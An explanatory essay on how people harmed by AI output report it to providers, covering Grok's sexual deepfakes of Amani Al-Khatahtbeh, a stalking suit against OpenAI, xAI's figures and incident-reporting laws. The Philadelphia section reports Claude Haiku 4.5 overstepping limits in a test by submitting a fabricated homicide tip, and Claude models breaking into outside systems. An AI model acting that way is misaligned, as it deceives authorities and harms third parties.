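Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, posted a photograph of herself on X in a fur coat and a hijab. Around 2 January 2026, she found that several accounts had replied asking Grok for sexual versions of it, and that Grok had posted them. Some showed her in bikinis or lingerie. In one, Grok had removed her hijab along with the rest of her outfit.

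Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) summarises the complaint that Al-Khatahtbeh filed against both companies on 18 November. She has not yet had to prove its allegations. According to the complaint, she reported the images to Grok and X at around the same time, and they then disappeared from her screen while "remaining viewable to all other users". She went to the police the next day, and about nine days later they advised her to make her account private. By 20 March, eleven weeks after her report, more of the images had gone, but some were still public.

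The hiding may have an innocent explanation. X has long hidden a post from the person who reports it, which spares them from seeing, for example, a stranger's insult again. But someone who reports a fake picture of herself may conclude that X has removed it, and she would need a friend or a second account to check. She will probably also be unable to see her evidence, so it is safer to save the link and a screenshot before reporting.

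Al-Khatahtbeh says she has never had an account with Grok or any other xAI product and never agreed to xAI's terms. She does have an X account, so X may still try to move her case to Texas under its own terms.

### Why companies promise so little

One of her seven claims is negligent undertaking. A company that takes on the job of protecting someone can be liable if it does so carelessly and that person is worse off or relied on it. Running a reporting channel looks a lot like taking on such a job.

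The Ninth Circuit rejected a claim for negligent undertaking in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her with nude photographs. She sent Yahoo a copy of her identity card and a signed statement, as its policy required, and heard nothing for months. A Yahoo executive then called her and promised to have the profiles removed, but they stayed up. The court held that Section 230 barred the negligence claim because deciding whether to remove a post is a publisher's job, but it let her sue over the broken promise.

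In 2024 the same court let a family sue the makers of Yolo, an anonymous messaging app, for allegedly never keeping their promise to unmask bullies. It rejected the family's claims about the app's design.

These rulings give companies a reason to promise as little as possible. A reporting form could support a lawsuit if it promises a decision within two days and the company misses the deadline, but probably not if it only thanks the sender for her feedback. Al-Khatahtbeh may be able to avoid the problem by showing that the pictures were the companies' own content. She argues in her complaint that "a user prompt is a request for material; it is not the material itself."

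She also relies on a California statute on sexually explicit deepfakes, which allows damages of $1,500 to $50,000 per violation, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. For ten pictures, that is $15,000 to $2.5 million. But the statute requires nudity or sexual conduct, so the bikini and lingerie pictures may not count, and removing a hijab would not count on its own, however degrading.

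The plaintiff's proposed injunction would require the companies to remove reported material within 72 hours of written notice. That is slower than the 48 hours allowed by the Take It Down Act, but if the companies missed the deadline, she could go back to the judge herself instead of waiting for the FTC to act.

### What a stranger can send, and to whom

By 2025 most of the large providers had some way for people without an account to report harm. In 2023 OpenAI introduced a form for people who want ChatGPT to stop giving out their personal data. OpenAI asks them for screenshots and the prompts that produced the output. Holmen could supply both because he had typed the question himself. The nurse in Lyon has neither because she heard about her supposed morphine theft from a recruiter.

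Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has accepted reports of harmful output by email, so the sender doesn't need an account but has to guess what information the company needs. Google has taken legal complaints about its Gemini chatbot through the kind of web form it uses for its other products. The form suits someone who can name the law the output breaks. Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint alleges that xAI had no process for removing reported intimate images within 48 hours, and calls such a process an industry standard.

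The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs has offered non-users a more useful tool, a free detector released in 2023 that lets anyone upload a recording and check whether the company's software probably made it. ElevenLabs has also said it can trace a clip to the account that generated it, and it reportedly suspended the customer behind the Biden robocall. Sharon Brightwell had no recording to upload, but someone who receives a cloned voicemail could at least use the detector to learn where to complain.

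In Europe, the GDPR's one-month deadline applies to some of these complaints, and a provider that refuses to act must give its reasons and tell the person where she can complain. An American who reports a false output or a dangerous user generally has no legal right to a reply, an explanation or an appeal.

### The woman who warned OpenAI

A report can also be a warning about what a user may do next. On 9 April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court over her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur. She alleges that months of conversations with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, had strengthened his delusions that he had cured sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. He allegedly used ChatGPT to write fake psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and employer.

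The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI received at least three warnings about Doe's ex-partner, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*. One came in August 2025, when the company's own safety system flagged him for "mass casualty weapons" and closed his account. An employee restored the account the next day, according to Shopifreaks' *A stalking victim is suing OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT fueled her abuser’s delusions* (2026). Doe later contacted the company herself. Harrison Dupré's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her* reports her allegation that OpenAI failed to intervene even as she begged it for help.

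If the records support Doe, she will have a simpler argument than the Tumbler Ridge families on one important point, because they have to show that OpenAI could have identified the people in danger, while she had told the company who she was. She would still have to persuade a court that OpenAI owed her a duty, because a letter from a stranger doesn't by itself create a special relationship. Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026) reports that she also claims GPT-4o was defectively designed, which doesn't depend on her warnings.

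On the Monday after Doe filed, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until 6 May, when he would consider a longer order, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Doe had told the court that the man had recently left a mental-health facility and that she was in immediate danger. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order required little of the company, and it couldn't stop the man from using another company's chatbot.

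OpenAI had some reason for caution when her report arrived, because an abusive man could make the same report about a former girlfriend to get her account closed. But a provider can compare a report with what it already knows. An accusation against a user with an ordinary history may deserve only a brief check, while the same accusation against a user whom the safety system had flagged a few months earlier should go to trained staff.

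Several other people in the cases above also wrote to a provider before they turned to a court or a regulator:

| Who reported | What the report concerned | Response | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina woman, to X and Grok | A bikini deepfake | X refused at first and removed it on the third day | Class action |
| Al-Khatahtbeh, to X and Grok | Sexualised images | Hidden from her; some still public after eleven weeks | Lawsuit |
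| Offlimits, to xAI and X | Grok's undressing of people | No reply in 15 days | Dutch court order |
| Doe, to OpenAI | A stalker's use of ChatGPT | No effective action, she alleges | Lawsuit and a temporary order |
| Holmen, to OpenAI | A false murder conviction | Template reply | Complaint to a regulator |
| Olejnik, to OpenAI | False and missing information about him | Ten weeks of letters and an offer to block his name | Complaint to a regulator |
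| Starbuck, to Google | False accusations | An employee answered the same day and later said she had failed | Lawsuit |

The table can't show how often reporting works, because people who get a quick and satisfactory answer seldom sue. Some of the responses are also known only from the complainant's account. But these complainants had lawyers, a public profile or unusual persistence, and someone with none of these seems unlikely to get a better answer.

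### What xAI counts

Companies could settle the matter by publishing figures on the reports they receive. xAI's figures for 2026 cover only its enforcement against people who used Grok to create child-exploitation images. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* gives them as 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and at least 244 arrests.

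That is roughly one arrest for every 300 reports. The other reports may still have been useful, since several can concern the same man, some concern people abroad, and an investigation can take more than a year. But the count doesn't measure the reports' quality. A tip with only an innocent photograph, like the one the Wyoming plaintiff describes, would count the same as a complete file.

All three numbers describe what xAI did about users. They don't show how many harmed people asked the company for help, how long they waited, how many it turned away or whether it told any of them the outcome. The numbers also concern children. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but no comparable duty exists for adults, so a woman in Al-Khatahtbeh's position doesn't appear in the figures.

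The EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms publish the number of notices they received and the median time they took to act. A provider could improve its figures by publishing the same data for reports from non-users, along with the share it rejected.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

People can't report harm they don't know about. Sometimes only the provider knows, particularly when the model acted during the provider's own tests and there was no outside user.

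On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open cases. Claude filled in the form for one of the murders, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

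Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after its AI model submitted it, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, or on 8 October, according to Landymore. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip, but the company then took another nine or ten days to tell the police.

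The police didn't know anything was wrong until then. They searched their records and found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair, but in this case it depended on a spam filter in Philadelphia. If the filter had missed the tip, a detective might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, and a man who happened to live on that street might have had to explain where he was on the night of the murder.

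Anthropic notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations in its report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public learned from the police which city was involved.

The company had been slow to detect more serious incidents too. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems because a misconfiguration had given them internet access. In a letter to Anthropic published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress complained that one incident from April went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and the members doubted that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In August, Anthropic found an older incident, from January.

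Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more incidents and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that a first scan had picked out, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected by the four incidents. The search shows that a large provider can look through its records for people it has harmed, but also that the provider decides when to start.

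### Laws that inform the state

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the ordinary deadline at 72 hours. Neither law requires the developer to tell the people affected.

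The threshold is also far too high for most of them. SB 53 is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers cases such as a loss of control over a model that injures somebody. The Philadelphia tip hurt nobody, so it wouldn't count, and neither would Al-Khatahtbeh's pictures or Holmen's murder story. Even the Tumbler Ridge shooting falls below the threshold for deaths and injuries.

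SB 53 does give outsiders one channel, since the Office of Emergency Services must also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. The same threshold applies to their reports. A person who used the channel would also struggle to learn about other people's incidents, because the law exempts the reports from public-records requests and has the state publish only anonymous summaries.

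Laws on stolen data treat the affected person differently. California has required companies to tell people about certain data breaches since 2003, and since January it has generally given them 30 days to do so. A company must write to a woman if a thief takes her Social Security number from its server. She would probably care more about a stranger using the company's image model to make a fake nude image of her, but the company has no duty to tell her about that, even if its staff have seen the picture and closed his account.

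Part of the explanation is practical. A company that loses customer records usually has the customers' addresses, but an AI provider may have only an image of the harmed person's face. Identifying her could require face recognition, which creates a new privacy problem for everyone whose photograph the provider checks. Notifying her is much easier if the user typed her name or she has already written to complain.

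### One report for every company

Researchers who find faults in AI systems have a related problem. They often don't know whom to tell or whether the company will sue them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes borrowing from computer security, where someone who finds a security flaw in a program normally tells its maker privately and gives the maker time to fix it before publishing. The paper recommends a standard flaw report, company programmes that accept such reports and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a central body to pass each report to every company whose system may have the same flaw.

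The proposal is for people who study models. A harmed person can rarely complete a researcher's report, because she doesn't know the prompt, the model version or how to reproduce the result. But the central body would solve one of her biggest problems, which is that she can't tell from a picture which model made it. She could send one report to the body, which could ask all the providers at once.

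Providers could check whether their models had generated a picture without seeing it. A common type of perceptual hash for images takes up 32 bytes, so a provider could store the hashes of a billion generated images in about 32 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. As with StopNCII, the harmed person would send only the hash, and each provider would check it against its list. If there was a match, she would know where to complain, and the provider might be able to find the account that generated the picture. The search would miss some cropped copies and anything made with an open-weight model on somebody's own computer.

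The SAFE AI Act, a draft federal law, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, which the news site Transformer published in December 2026. The act would also put government evaluators inside the companies. It is only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

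That liability would fit the Philadelphia tip and the break-ins well, because Anthropic admits it didn't intend them and there was no outside user to blame. It would help Al-Khatahtbeh less. Users asked Grok for those pictures and got them, so xAI could say the model did what its users intended. She might answer that xAI's own rules forbade such pictures, and much would depend on whose intention the final text refers to.

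Liability could also make companies less willing to look for harm. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts although no law required it to, and a company that had to pay for whatever it found might search less thoroughly. Congress could reduce this problem by lowering the penalties for a company that finds an incident itself and promptly tells the people affected, without reducing those people's compensation.

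### Costs, false reports and the user's privacy

Companies will object to the cost of a common channel. Suppose a provider received 100,000 reports a year and staff spent 15 minutes on each. That would take 25,000 hours, or about 15 people working full time. OpenAI or Google could easily afford this, so cost is a weak reason to excuse the largest companies. A company with 20 employees could not, which is a good reason to exempt small firms or let them share a service.

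False reports are harder to deal with, as they are under the 48-hour removal rule. A competitor could flood a provider with complaints about true statements, and AI can now write them by the thousand. Asking for more proof keeps out some of these reports, but also excludes people like the nurse, who never saw the conversation. A better rule would require only thin evidence for the provider to search its own records, and more before it blocks an answer or closes an account. The user should be able to appeal. The person who reported should learn whether the provider acted, but not what the user typed.

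Privacy is the most serious objection to automatic notice. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to leave her violent husband, move money out of their joint account and copy the messages on his phone. Software that looks for people at risk of theft or surveillance might identify the husband as the victim and warn him, which could put her in far more danger than he had ever been in.

A trained reviewer would probably see what was going on, so a person should read a user's conversation before the provider sends any notice about it. The provider could also limit notices to cases where it has already acted against the user, for example by closing his account over an intimate deepfake. Incidents during a company's own tests are much simpler. No customer typed the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so Anthropic had nobody's privacy to weigh against telling the police on 28 September.
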